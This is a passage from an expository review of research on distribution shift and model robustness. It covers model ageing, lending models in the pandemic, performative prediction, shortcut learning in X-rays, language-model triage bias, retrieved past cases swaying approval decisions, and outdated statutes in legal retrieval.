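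The ratio also doesn't adjust for cases that became harder to predict. If a stock's price doubles and it keeps moving by the same percentage each day, the squared error in dollars quadruples, even if the forecaster is as skilled as before.

Vela and colleagues describe ageing as a separate phenomenon that changes in the data may trigger but do not fully explain. This seems too strong. A fixed model gives the same answer to the same case however old the model is, so its expected error can change only if the cases change. Their results support a narrower claim, that the same change in the data can make one model far less accurate while barely affecting another.

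### Why equally accurate models age differently

Testing models on cases from the same period as their training data may not show which model will stay accurate later. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, trained two tree-based models on data from 2015 to predict whether a person was using health care. The models were almost equally accurate on other cases from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in the following years.

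In July 2026, Holzinger and Colletti looked for a pattern in such differences among neural networks. They trained networks on all cases before each of a series of cutoff dates, then tested them on later cases. They measured decay as the gap between a network's score on held-out cases from its last training period and its average score on later periods.

Holzinger and Colletti's longest dataset has 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1905 and 2013, and the task is to predict whether each is labelled male or female. The best convolutional networks, which look for small patterns anywhere in an image, correctly classified about 93% of portraits from the period they were trained on and about 79% of later ones, a drop of nearly 14 points. The smallest multilayer perceptron, a network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, started at 69% and lost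 7 points. Networks that other developers had already trained on large image collections, and that Holzinger and Colletti left unchanged except for a final layer, lost 8 to 10 points.

Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the clues each network uses. Hairstyles and clothing may separate the sexes very well within one period, but they change with fashion. The researchers did not isolate these clues or match the networks for size. In several families, the smallest networks lost less accuracy than the larger ones, so size may account for part of the difference.

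They conclude that the most accurate model at training time is often the least robust later. That fairly describes the drop in accuracy, but it would be a poor reason to choose the perceptron, which was still 17 points less accurate than the convolutional networks on later portraits. The perceptron's drop was also smaller partly because it started closer to the accuracy of guessing, which would be right about half the time. It began 19 points above guessing and lost 37% of that advantage, while the convolutional networks began 43 points above and lost about 32%. Their lead over the perceptron disappeared only in the most distant years, as every network approached the level of guessing.

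The pattern was weaker for text. When the task was to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, networks that took account of word order fitted data from their own period best and lost the most accuracy afterwards. When the task was to sort scientific papers by subject, the choice of network made little difference to how fast accuracy declined. All the families of network trained on the papers began with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 and lost about 0.03. They all used the same existing language model, which probably captured most of what they needed to recognise a topic.

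### Changing requests to language models

Developers often train language models on requests that people typed into earlier models. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied what happens when later requests differ from the training requests. They took 479,000 English requests, with the first reply to each, from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They drew 27 training sets from these requests, each limited to one period, group of users or region, and trained three open models on each set, producing 81 models.

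In each of 192 settings, a model trained on one kind of request was compared with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model trained on requests like those in the test. Both answered the same 100 requests, and GPT-4o, a larger language model, picked the better reply or declared a tie. For example, one model had training data up to month 3 and its oracle had data up to month 7. On new requests from month 7, the older model lost 53% of the comparisons and won 30%.

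Averaged over all settings, models lost 73% of comparisons with their oracles. This does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%, and the study did not count how many replies were wrong. If the training data made no difference, a model would win about as often as it lost, so the loss rate needs to be compared with the win rate.

| Difference between training and test requests | Settings | Lost | Won | Tied |
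|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Time alone therefore reduced performance fairly little over these 13 months. Excluding ties, the older models won about 46% of comparisons, though they tended to do worse as the gap grew. Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of earlier and later requests and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to give more explicit formatting instructions.

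The size of the shift does not easily explain why losses were much larger between user groups than over time. On a scale where 1 means two collections of text are alike, requests from different user groups scored 0.61 and requests from different periods scored 0.54, so the user groups were slightly more alike. The design of the tests may explain part of the difference in losses. In the tests over time, the oracle's training data also included the earlier months, so the two models were trained on similar material. In the tests between user groups, the oracle was trained on requests from the same group that supplied the test. Heavy users often sent near-identical requests built from a template, so their oracle may have been trained on close copies of the test requests. The three base models were also fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might lose less.

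### Harder cases or an outdated model

Both models answered the same requests, so harder requests alone would not explain why the older one did worse. A fall in a single model's accuracy over time is more ambiguous. Suppose a model classified 95% of cases correctly in 2020 and 80% in 2025. If a new model fitted to cases from 2025 gets only 82% right, the cases have become harder and refitting would gain only two percentage points. If the new model gets 95% right, the cases are as easy as before and the old model is out of date.

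Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn this comparison into a score. They write A(t, τ) for the accuracy in period τ of a model fitted to period t, so A(τ, τ) is the accuracy of a new model fitted to period τ itself. The ratio

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

is 0.98 if the 2025 cases are harder and 0.84 if the old model is out of date. Iovine and colleagues cap it at 1. Their temporal adaptation score covers several later periods at once, dividing the old model's average accuracy over those periods by the average for new models. They also define a stability horizon, the furthest period in which g still reaches a chosen limit.

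On the yearbook portraits, one of their models was about 99% accurate on its own period around 1970 and about 77% accurate on later years. Its adaptation score was about 90%, which implies that new models averaged about 86% on those later years. So about 13 points of the 22-point gap came from harder portraits and about 9 from the model's age. The accuracy drops Holzinger and Colletti found on the same collection reflect both causes, though their networks were all tested on the same portraits.

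The choice of score can also change which model looks best. On satellite images, the method with the highest accuracy on the period it was trained on, 33%, later achieved 63% of what a new model could. Another method had 31% accuracy on its training period but later achieved 80% of what a new model could.

A score of 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing between two equally common classes would score 58% against a new model that is right 86% of the time. The old model will also look better than it should if the new model is weak, which may happen when it is fitted to a period with few cases. The score requires labels from the later period, so nobody can calculate it for a loan book until those loans have been repaid or gone bad.

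How hard it is to predict who will repay a loan depends on which features the lender has on file. If income has become a poorer guide to repayment, a new model fitted to the same features will also be less accurate. The lender would then need to ask applicants for different information.

### Lending models in the pandemic

The 2020 pandemic changed borrowers' circumstances within weeks. In a Bank of England survey that August, around 35% of banks said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey covered 32 banks, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*, so about 11 banks reported worse performance.

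Bholat and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to rising unemployment and to mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models as well, so the problem was not specific to machine learning. The mix of borrowers may also have changed, because the government guaranteed one kind of business loan in full and lenders granted it without assessing creditworthiness. Banks could describe the effect on their models only as small or large, and the survey had no question about whether ranking or calibration had worsened.

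Data on individual loans are more reassuring. In *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, Rau and Shuaib (2022) examined 591,400 loans from 2017 to 2021 on a British peer-to-peer platform, which matches borrowers with private lenders. Using XGBoost, they found that the most important predictors of default stayed much the same. Total debt ranked first in three-quarters of the three-month periods they tested and second or third in the rest. Total debt and the age of the borrower's accounts were the leading predictors both before and during the pandemic.

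This suggests that the features the model learned to use from old loans were still useful, but not that its predicted probabilities were right. Defaults were also harder to predict for short-term loans than for longer ones, especially during the pandemic, and differences in default rates did not explain the gap. Rau and Shuaib point out that short loans have higher monthly payments relative to income. A borrower who loses income is therefore more likely to miss payments, and the original application would not show that loss.

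The pandemic also affected which loans were labeled as defaults. Rau and Shuaib count a loan as a default once the borrower is more than three months late. From March 2020, borrowers could take payment holidays, so someone who had lost a job could avoid default for a while. Borrowers with a higher predicted risk took more of these holidays, with a sharp jump among those whose predicted risk was near 50%. If the holidays postponed defaults, the records would be missing defaults among the borrowers for whom the model predicted many, and the model would appear to overestimate risk.

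The two sources are compatible because features that separated safer from riskier borrowers in 2019 could still have done so in 2020, even if banks had to recalibrate the probabilities.

### Models that change the cases they predict

Loan applicants can respond to the rule that a lender uses, whereas a forecast doesn't change a heatwave. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings. The lender's model subtracts ten points for each unit of debt and adds five for each unit of savings. If she uses all her savings to pay off half her debt, she gains five points per unit, although her debt minus her savings is still $20,000.

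The effect on accuracy depends on whether her risk has also changed. If she is now as safe as other people with $20,000 of debt and no savings, the change is only covariate shift, and the model's estimate for her is still right. Chen and colleagues assume this in one of their two main examples. Earlier work assumed that applicants improve their features without becoming more creditworthy. In that case, low debt becomes a weaker sign of creditworthiness, and the model has caused a concept shift.

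Chen and colleagues credit the general theory, performative prediction, to Perdomo and colleagues (2020). Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. In performative prediction, the population depends on the model in use. The performative risk of a model with parameters θ is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the model's error on it, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people respond to the model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the population it produces, so that refitting on new cases would give the same model.

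A stable model need not be optimal. Suppose, for example, that a lender charges a group of borrowers more interest when their predicted risk is higher, and the extra interest makes some of them default. If the model predicts a risk of θ for everyone in the group, the actual default rate is 4% + θ/2. The first model, fitted to loans from before this pricing began, predicts 4%, and the resulting interest raises defaults to 6%. A model refitted to these loans predicts 6%, and defaults rise to 7%. Further refits raise defaults to 7.5% and then 7.75%, approaching 8%, where the prediction matches the actual rate and the model is stable. If each extra percentage point in the prediction added more than a point to the default rate, refitting would move the predictions further from any stable value.

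With the Brier score as the measure of error, the performative risk in this example is 0.04 + 0.42θ. The stable model, at θ = 8%, scores about 0.074. A model that predicted no defaults would score 0.04, the best possible, even though 4% of borrowers would still default. Its score is better because its forecast keeps interest rates low, which prevents some defaults. The stable model is calibrated, but its higher forecast raises interest rates and so helps cause the defaults it predicts.

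For responses that are harder to foresee, Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage, adapting an earlier result about shifts in general:

error after the response ≤ error before + λ + d/2

λ is the smallest total error that any single model of the same type could have on the old and new populations combined. It is large when the same features have come to mean different things. d/2 is the largest difference between the two populations in how often any two such models disagree, which depends only on the mix of cases. A lender cannot calculate λ in advance, because it has no outcomes yet for people who have responded to the new model.

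Forward-in-time tests also cannot show how applicants will react to the new model, even if it scores perfectly, because the later cases come from people who were responding to whatever rule the lender used at the time.

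## Irrelevant information and misleading past cases

A model can also fail in new conditions because of what it learned from past cases. It uses any feature that reduces its errors on the training cases, even if the feature happens to be linked to the outcome only because of how those cases were collected. The loss of that link in new conditions is a concept shift.

In shortcut learning, deep networks come to rely on rules that work on benchmark data but fail when conditions change. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) credits the formal account of the problem to Geirhos and colleagues.

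### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Chest X-rays are a well-studied example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems, including 112,120 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on different combinations of these images, then tested them on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training cases. Performance varied substantially between hospital systems.

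As a simplified example, suppose a developer combines 5,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 30% of the patients have pneumonia, with 5,000 from hospital B, where 2% do. A network could learn to recognise hospital A's machine from a mark it leaves on every image, and give every image from hospital A one score and every image from hospital B a lower one. Its AUC on the combined images would be 0.76, although it had learned nothing about lungs. At a third hospital whose machine leaves no such mark, every image would get the same score and the AUC would be 0.5.

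A random test would not reveal the problem because its images come from the same two hospitals. A forward-in-time test would not reveal it either if both hospitals kept their machines and their mix of patients. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would reveal it, since the network scores 0.5 within each one, but the developer would first have to suspect that the hospital mattered.

Removing the suspected shortcuts may still leave others. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The researchers had already dealt with large age differences between the two groups of patients and with artefacts from low-resolution images, and had cropped each image to the lungs. The networks still picked up differences between the data sources. The paper suggests this may be because sicker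 patients were lying down rather than standing, or because a COVID-19 ward had its own X-ray machine.

Such features also occur in data other than images. A model used to warn of sepsis, for example, may rely on what clinicians have already done for the patient.

### Irrelevant details in medical triage

A language model that gives triage advice receives the patient's whole message, including details that are irrelevant to how urgent the symptoms are. Researchers can test whether these details affect the advice by changing them while keeping the symptoms the same.

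In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 6,232 versions of clinical cases. The researchers excluded cases where gender was medically relevant, then switched or removed the patient's gender in some versions and made the patient's language more colourful or more uncertain in others. The models decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority view of three physicians on the original version counted as correct.

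On the original versions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original versions, but its accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

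GPT-4o wrote the altered versions and may have accidentally changed the medical content of some cases. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of change, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' stability is weak evidence in their favour, because the researchers selected the cases for it. The models' losses are more informative, although two versions of a case can differ medically and still lead to the same yes-or-no recommendation.

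All five models were old by the time the study appeared. Newer models still show similar effects, though some show them much less than others. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same two-week headache, with blurred vision and morning nausea, to three models that were current in mid-2026. Some messages also included a US ZIP code from a rich or poor area.

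Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 75.1% of its replies to messages with a poor area's ZIP code and 63.7% of its replies to messages with a rich area's, a gap of 11.4 points. The rate was higher for the poor area in all six pairs of areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no gap, and GPT-5.4-mini showed a gap of 2.0 points that ran in the expected direction in only two of the six pairs. None of Gemini's 2,100 replies mentioned income or location, so a hospital that checked only the model's explanations would not have noticed the effect. Telling Gemini to ignore where the patient lived reduced its gap to 5.8 points.

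When the message stated the patient's circumstances outright, such as having no insurance, all three models changed their recommendations. The gap between the highest and lowest referral rates was 50 percentage points for Gemini, 37 for Claude and 13 for GPT. Each rate came from only 30 replies, so GPT's gap amounts to about four replies.

This information may be relevant, because an uninsured patient may be unable to get a specialist appointment, which makes the emergency room a more sensible choice. Wong accepts this argument but points out that these symptoms need urgent evaluation in any patient, so the argument doesn't explain why the models sent fewer of the better-off patients to the emergency room. He also notes that a ZIP code describes an area and may be a poor guide to one patient's access to care. His test used only one set of symptoms.

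Other people's opinions can have a similar effect. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In half the cases, two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable. In those cases, adding that friends or family had played down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 recommendations that shifted after such a remark, 30 were still medically acceptable. The remarks had no significant effect on clearer cases. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect either, though the study was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

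*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of other models on all 16 versions of two of these cases, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the diabetes versions, and its recommendations varied most when the message included the reassuring remarks.

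They also found that the required form of the answer could matter more than anything about the patient. In their own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care when it had to choose one of four letters, but did so in all 25 trials when it could answer freely. The opposite happened on the four emergencies from the original study, where six models recommended less than emergency care in 17% of answers to the original prompt and in 50% of free-text answers to the same cases in a patient's words. The free-text answers usually advised seeing a doctor the same day, which was scored as "within 24–48 hours". Some of the variation in triage tests therefore comes from how advice is converted into a score.

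These triage studies did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Both were among the large models in a November 2026 study, which examined a different kind of added text, past cases.

### Past cases beside a close call

A past case, unlike a ZIP code, is supposed to influence the decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence of a past case's facts from the influence of its recorded decision. The paper is a version of the refund-policy study mentioned earlier under another title.

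The researchers wrote requests under nine public policies, including Apple's warranty, Southwest Airlines' refund rules and the American tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. They chose 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese language model, which approved them on some attempts and denied them on others. For each one, they had near-copies with a few facts changed so that the policy clearly called for either approval or denial.

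DeepSeek then decided each request after being shown three near-copies of that request. The researchers varied the near-copies' facts and recorded decisions separately, so some had a decision that contradicted their facts and others had no decision. Each combination produced 390 decisions, six for each request. The table shows the share of requests that DeepSeek approved.

| Facts of the three past cases | Recorded as approved | No decision recorded | Recorded as denied |
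|---|---|---|---|
| Approvable | 44.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| Deniable | 73.6% | 59.2% | 28.7% |

Changing the decisions recorded in the past cases from deny to approve raised the approval rate by an average of 41.7 points (38.5 when the facts of those cases supported approval and 44.9 when they supported denial). But when no decisions were recorded, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower with past cases whose facts supported approval than with those whose facts supported denial.

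One of the policies covers refunds from Steam, an online games store owned by Valve. In the paper's example, a customer in a stored case asks for a refund on in-game currency for a game that Valve did not make. Rule 3 in the study's version of the policy excludes such purchases, so the case should be recorded as a denial. Suppose an employee recorded an approval by mistake, and the system retrieves the case when another customer makes a similar but borderline request. DeepSeek is then more likely to approve the new request, both because the stored case was approved and because the new request looks stronger beside one that clearly breaks a rule.

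The averages in the table suggest how much such mistakes could affect decisions. Across the nine policies, DeepSeek approved 73.6% of requests when it saw three past cases that should have been denied but were recorded as approvals. It approved 28.7% when the same cases were correctly recorded as denials. The new customer's facts and the written rules were the same in both conditions.

Correct past cases also lowered DeepSeek's approval rate, whether they were approvals or denials. It approved 55.1% of the requests when shown no past cases, 44.1% when shown correctly approved ones and 28.7% when shown correctly denied ones.

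### Why approvable cases lead to denials

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the facts. The model may detect what the new request lacks compared with cases that clearly qualify. Or strong cases may raise the standard the model applies, whatever the new request lacks. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

Under the first explanation, the model would be reasoning well if the policy required the missing facts. As a check, human annotators decided 40 of the 65 requests and reached a clear answer on 39. If approvable cases helped the model find real defects, they should mainly have reduced approvals of requests that people would deny. But approvals fell by about as much for the 20 requests that the annotators denied (23.3 points) as for the 19 that they approved (24.6 points), where the drop moved the model away from the human answer.

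A designer worried about wrong records might show past cases without their decisions. This would remove the label effect but leave the effect of the facts, which is still large.

### How far the results extend

Near-copies are an extreme test, since an ordinary store may contain nothing so similar to a new request. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues compared each request's own near-copies with those of another request under the same policy. The label effect was 42.7 points with a request's own near-copies and 9.0 points with the other request's. The uncertainty interval for the second figure reached zero. The effect of the facts shrank much less, from 29.0 to 22.3 points. The two sets of cases also differed in the rules they involved, so similarity may not explain the whole difference.

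The choice of close calls also matters. On 72 cases outside the selection, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, the label effect was only 4.0 points and narrowly missed the study's statistical criterion. This offers limited reassurance, because those cases appeared only beside near-copies of other requests, which had little effect even on the close calls.

Another model's results suggest that near-copies can also affect decisions that are not close. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna decided the same 65 requests. Its label effect was 32.7 points, and the facts had an effect of 21.0 points in the opposite direction. Only 14 of the requests were close calls for Luna. On the 45 that it had decided the same way all six times without past cases, the label effect was still 27.2 points.

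The study's abstract summarises a broader comparison with three Claude and three GPT models, and gives a slightly lower label effect for DeepSeek, 39.1 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. The researchers detected no such effect for the two largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and with one set of near-copies Sol moved away from the recorded decisions. But the effect of the facts appeared in all six models, ranging from 13 to 41 points. A stronger model may therefore be less likely to copy a wrong decision but still be sensitive to which cases the search program retrieves.

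The researchers invented all the requests and wrote them to fit their own paraphrases of the policies. People checked the 40 requests but only 20 of the past cases, though they agreed with the intended decision on all 20 cases. The study is better evidence that a recorded decision can change an outcome than of how often this happens, because the percentages come from deliberately difficult requests placed beside deliberately similar cases. A company can't use these percentages to estimate how many of its real decisions would change.

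### Re-deciding stored cases

One safeguard against wrong records is to check each stored decision before showing it. Yao and colleagues tested this with a store of 468 cases under fictional policies. For each of 34 borderline cases, a keyword search picked the three best matches. Before DeepSeek saw the matches, a checker model (either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5) decided each one from its facts alone, and this new decision replaced the stored one. In one version, the checker decided each match in a separate call. In a cheaper version, it first screened all three together and looked again at only some of them.

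The researchers switched a quarter of the stored decisions at random. Their goal, set in advance, was for checking to remove at least 70% of the resulting shift in DeepSeek's decisions. Suppose a request retrieves two cases that deserve denial and one that deserves approval, but one of the denials is stored as an approval, so DeepSeek receives two approvals instead of one. If this changes its decision on the request from deny to approve, the change counts towards the shift. The checkers removed an estimated 31–50% of the shift, short of the goal, and the results were too uncertain to show that they had removed any.

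This measure also counts mistakes the checkers would make even if every stored decision were correct. An additional analysis instead measured how far each method still moved decisions toward the wrong stored labels, compared with using an error-free store. The table gives the results in percentage points, for errors placed at random and for errors among the cases the search ranked highest. The last column gives the accuracy on 44 other cases with a clear answer, when the errors were random.

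| What DeepSeek received | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases | Accuracy on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 | 94.7% |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work out each one again | 10.8 | 39.2 | 97.0% |
| Stored decisions, majority of four attempts | 17.6 | 43.1 | 97.7% |
| Decisions replaced by a checker (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 | 94.7–97.0% |
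| Facts without decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 | 96.2% |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 | 89.4% |

In this analysis, checking removed most of the effect of wrong records. The researchers added this analysis after making their original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the planned test. DeepSeek could also look like a better checker than it is, because it had already confirmed the correct labels of many of the stored cases, though Haiku did about as well.

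The cheaper alternatives to checking the past decisions were less dependable. Telling DeepSeek to work out the decisions again made almost no difference when the errors were in the top-ranked cases. Taking the majority answer from four attempts didn't help either, because all four attempts received the same wrong records. Removing the decisions worked about as well as checking them when the errors were random, but less well when the errors were in the top-ranked cases.

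### The case for showing past cases

The main argument for showing past cases is consistency. Two customers with the same facts should get the same answer, but written rules leave some requests undecided. When a policy can reasonably support either decision, following an earlier one is a fair way to choose, so a designer would want the labels on past cases to have some effect on close calls.

The near-copies in this study complicate that argument because they differed from the new request in the facts that made them clear approvals or denials. Copying their decisions was therefore not necessarily treating like cases alike. Showing DeepSeek past cases also did not make it fully consistent. When it decided the fictional requests again with the same correctly labelled cases, 14.7% of its decisions changed.

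Past cases may help more when a request has a definite answer. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek 24 cases that required one step of arithmetic, such as counting the days since a purchase against a 14-day limit. It was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with three correctly decided past cases, and 81.2% with three wrongly decided ones. With only 24 cases, the difference between correct and wrong decisions could be due to chance. On the 44 clear cases in the table above, accuracy was higher with stored decisions than without past cases, even though a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong.

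The argument for using past cases is therefore strongest when the cases show how to apply a rule and someone has checked the decisions in them. It is weaker for close calls, where a wrong record can decide the outcome and there may be no clear answer to check it against. If the system adds its own decisions to the store, one mistake can affect decisions on later requests and produce more wrong records.

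A company can measure this risk in its own system by running a sample of recent requests twice, once with the stored decisions and once with those decisions reversed. Accurate records matter most for the requests whose outcomes change. Re-deciding stored cases could also catch decisions that were correct under a policy the company has since replaced, if the checker is given the current policy.

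## Outdated information

A stored decision can become wrong when someone replaces the policy behind it. Facts about the person or situation can also change before a decision is made, and so can rules and guidelines. A language model can repeat rules that were correct when it was trained but are now outdated.

### How the error enters

Suppose an applicant has a salaried job when she applies for a loan, then leaves it to become self-employed before the lender decides. The model still receives "salaried" and estimates her default risk at 2% instead of 10%. She is the person most likely to notice that the information is outdated. Her file looks complete, so the lender would have to ask her again or check with her employer to find the error. If she defaults, she will look like one of the 2% of salaried borrowers who were expected to default.

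An outdated rule usually reaches a language model through a document, for example when a search program finds last year's lending policy and adds it to the model's input. The model may quote that policy accurately, so a reviewer who compares the answer with the document will find no mistake. Only someone who knows about the newer policy, or looks for one, would notice that the rule is outdated.

A language model can apply an outdated rule it learned in training, even if none of the documents it is given contain that rule. It learns from text written before a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and has no information about later changes unless its input mentions them. Neither the applicant nor a reviewer can see where such a rule came from, but the people who run the system can test it on rules that changed recently. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested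 12 models on medical recommendations that official sources had reversed. All 12 were right nearly every time if the reversal was years old. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 61% for a small Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent reversals involved different questions, which may also have been harder.

### Two versions of one rule

Retrieval can correct an outdated model, but only if the search returns the right version of a document. Many search programs convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Two versions of a rule may differ by only a few words, so their embeddings are almost the same.

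Section 81a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure changed in 2017.

| Version | In force | Who may order a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver |
|---|---|---|
| Older | Until 23 August 2017 | A judge, or the police if waiting would endanger the investigation |
| Newer | From 24 August 2017 | The police, without a judge |

Suppose that on 3 March 2017 a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order is unlawful because the older version of the law applies, but a system that used the newest text would classify it as lawful. A system that selects the text by similarity may also choose the wrong version, because the newer text has an exception for traffic offences that the older one lacks and so probably resembles a question about a drunk driver more closely.

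The size of a change in wording is also a poor guide to its effect. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai bankruptcy rule that protected certain buyers from "the two preceding sections" in its 1941 text and only from "Section 115" in its 1999 text. That change reversed the answer in a real case. Replacing "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in the divorce rules did not change the answer in another case.

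Searching by a rule's number doesn't help either, because the number usually stays the same when the rule changes. Under Article 219 of the French tax code, the standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) reports an average of 5.7 versions per article in this code, and 94 versions of one article.

### German questions tied to a date

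The blood-sample case comes from Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, who tested language models on 312 questions about German statutes. A language model generated the questions, and three people with legal training accepted 312 of the 697 it produced. There were three types:

- 115 post-cutoff questions, about events after a rule had changed, where the change came too late for the model's training. The newest text is the right one.
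- 113 pre-amendment questions, about events before a rule changed, like the blood sample. An older text is the right one.
- 84 multi-provision questions, which need several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The liability cap was €1 million at the time and is now €1.5 million, so the current text would award the company €200,000 too much.

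The models answered under four conditions. They used their memory alone, searched the web, or received provisions from a collection of dated statutes in one of two ways. In both statute conditions, a program took the date from the question and removed every version not in force then. One method ranked the remaining provisions by similarity, and the other let the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The table shows the percentage of answers whose legal conclusion another language model gave full marks.

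| Model and question type | Memory alone | Web search | Date filter, then similarity | Date filter, then table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, post-cutoff | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, post-cutoff | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, pre-amendment | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-amendment | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, pre-amendment | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
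| ChatGPT-5.2, multi-provision | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, multi-provision | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, multi-provision | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

Both methods with a date filter beat web search in every row of the table. The percentages overstate performance in all conditions, because many questions had yes-or-no answers that a model could guess. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of its questions but never received full marks for its reasoning. With the date filter, it received full marks for its reasoning on almost half.

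Prior and colleagues also split the pre-amendment and multi-provision questions by whether the events happened before or after 30 October 2014. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions about the later events. No other condition showed a significant difference. If the models' training had caused the advantage, it should also have appeared when the models answered from memory. Prior and colleagues therefore attribute it to web search, which tends to favour newer pages, though they call their evidence for a recency bias mixed.

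The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the date filter. The models also received clean statutory text, and for the post-cutoff questions, a store of current law would have contained the right version even without the filter. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter for some questions, but they give no figures. The models' scores from memory may also be too low, because the prompt told them to rely only on the legal texts provided, but none were provided in that condition.

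### What the wrong version costs

Two other studies compared current law with the law in force at the relevant date, and their results look very different. Cymbler and colleagues, who work for the companies Talia and Databricks, asked 11 models 209 questions about figures in French tax law on particular dates. The models answered 3.0% correctly from memory, 2.7% with the current text of the right article, and 98.3% when the system searched for the article and selected the version by date.

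The two low figures largely result from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that no model had answered from memory, and the current text contained the answer to only one of them. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that models can reliably find a number once they have the right version. Most of the questions named the article, which made the search easier.

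Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 13 open models on 1,670 real Thai court cases, including many in which the change in the law made no difference. They gave the models the sections of law that the court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or in their current form. On a scale from 0 to 10, based on the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination, the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 for amended sections. The average fell by 0.45 where the rule itself had changed and did not fall where only the wording had changed. For repealed sections, which have no current text, it fell by 0.79.

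These averages are small partly because the models applied the law poorly even when given the right text, and none scored above 5.8. Better models lost more, up to 0.45 points on amended sections and 1.35 on repealed ones. When the models had to search for the law themselves, limiting the search to text in force on the decision date raised scores by 0.11 and 0.47 points. The search found the right sections 48% of the time with this limit and 40% without it.

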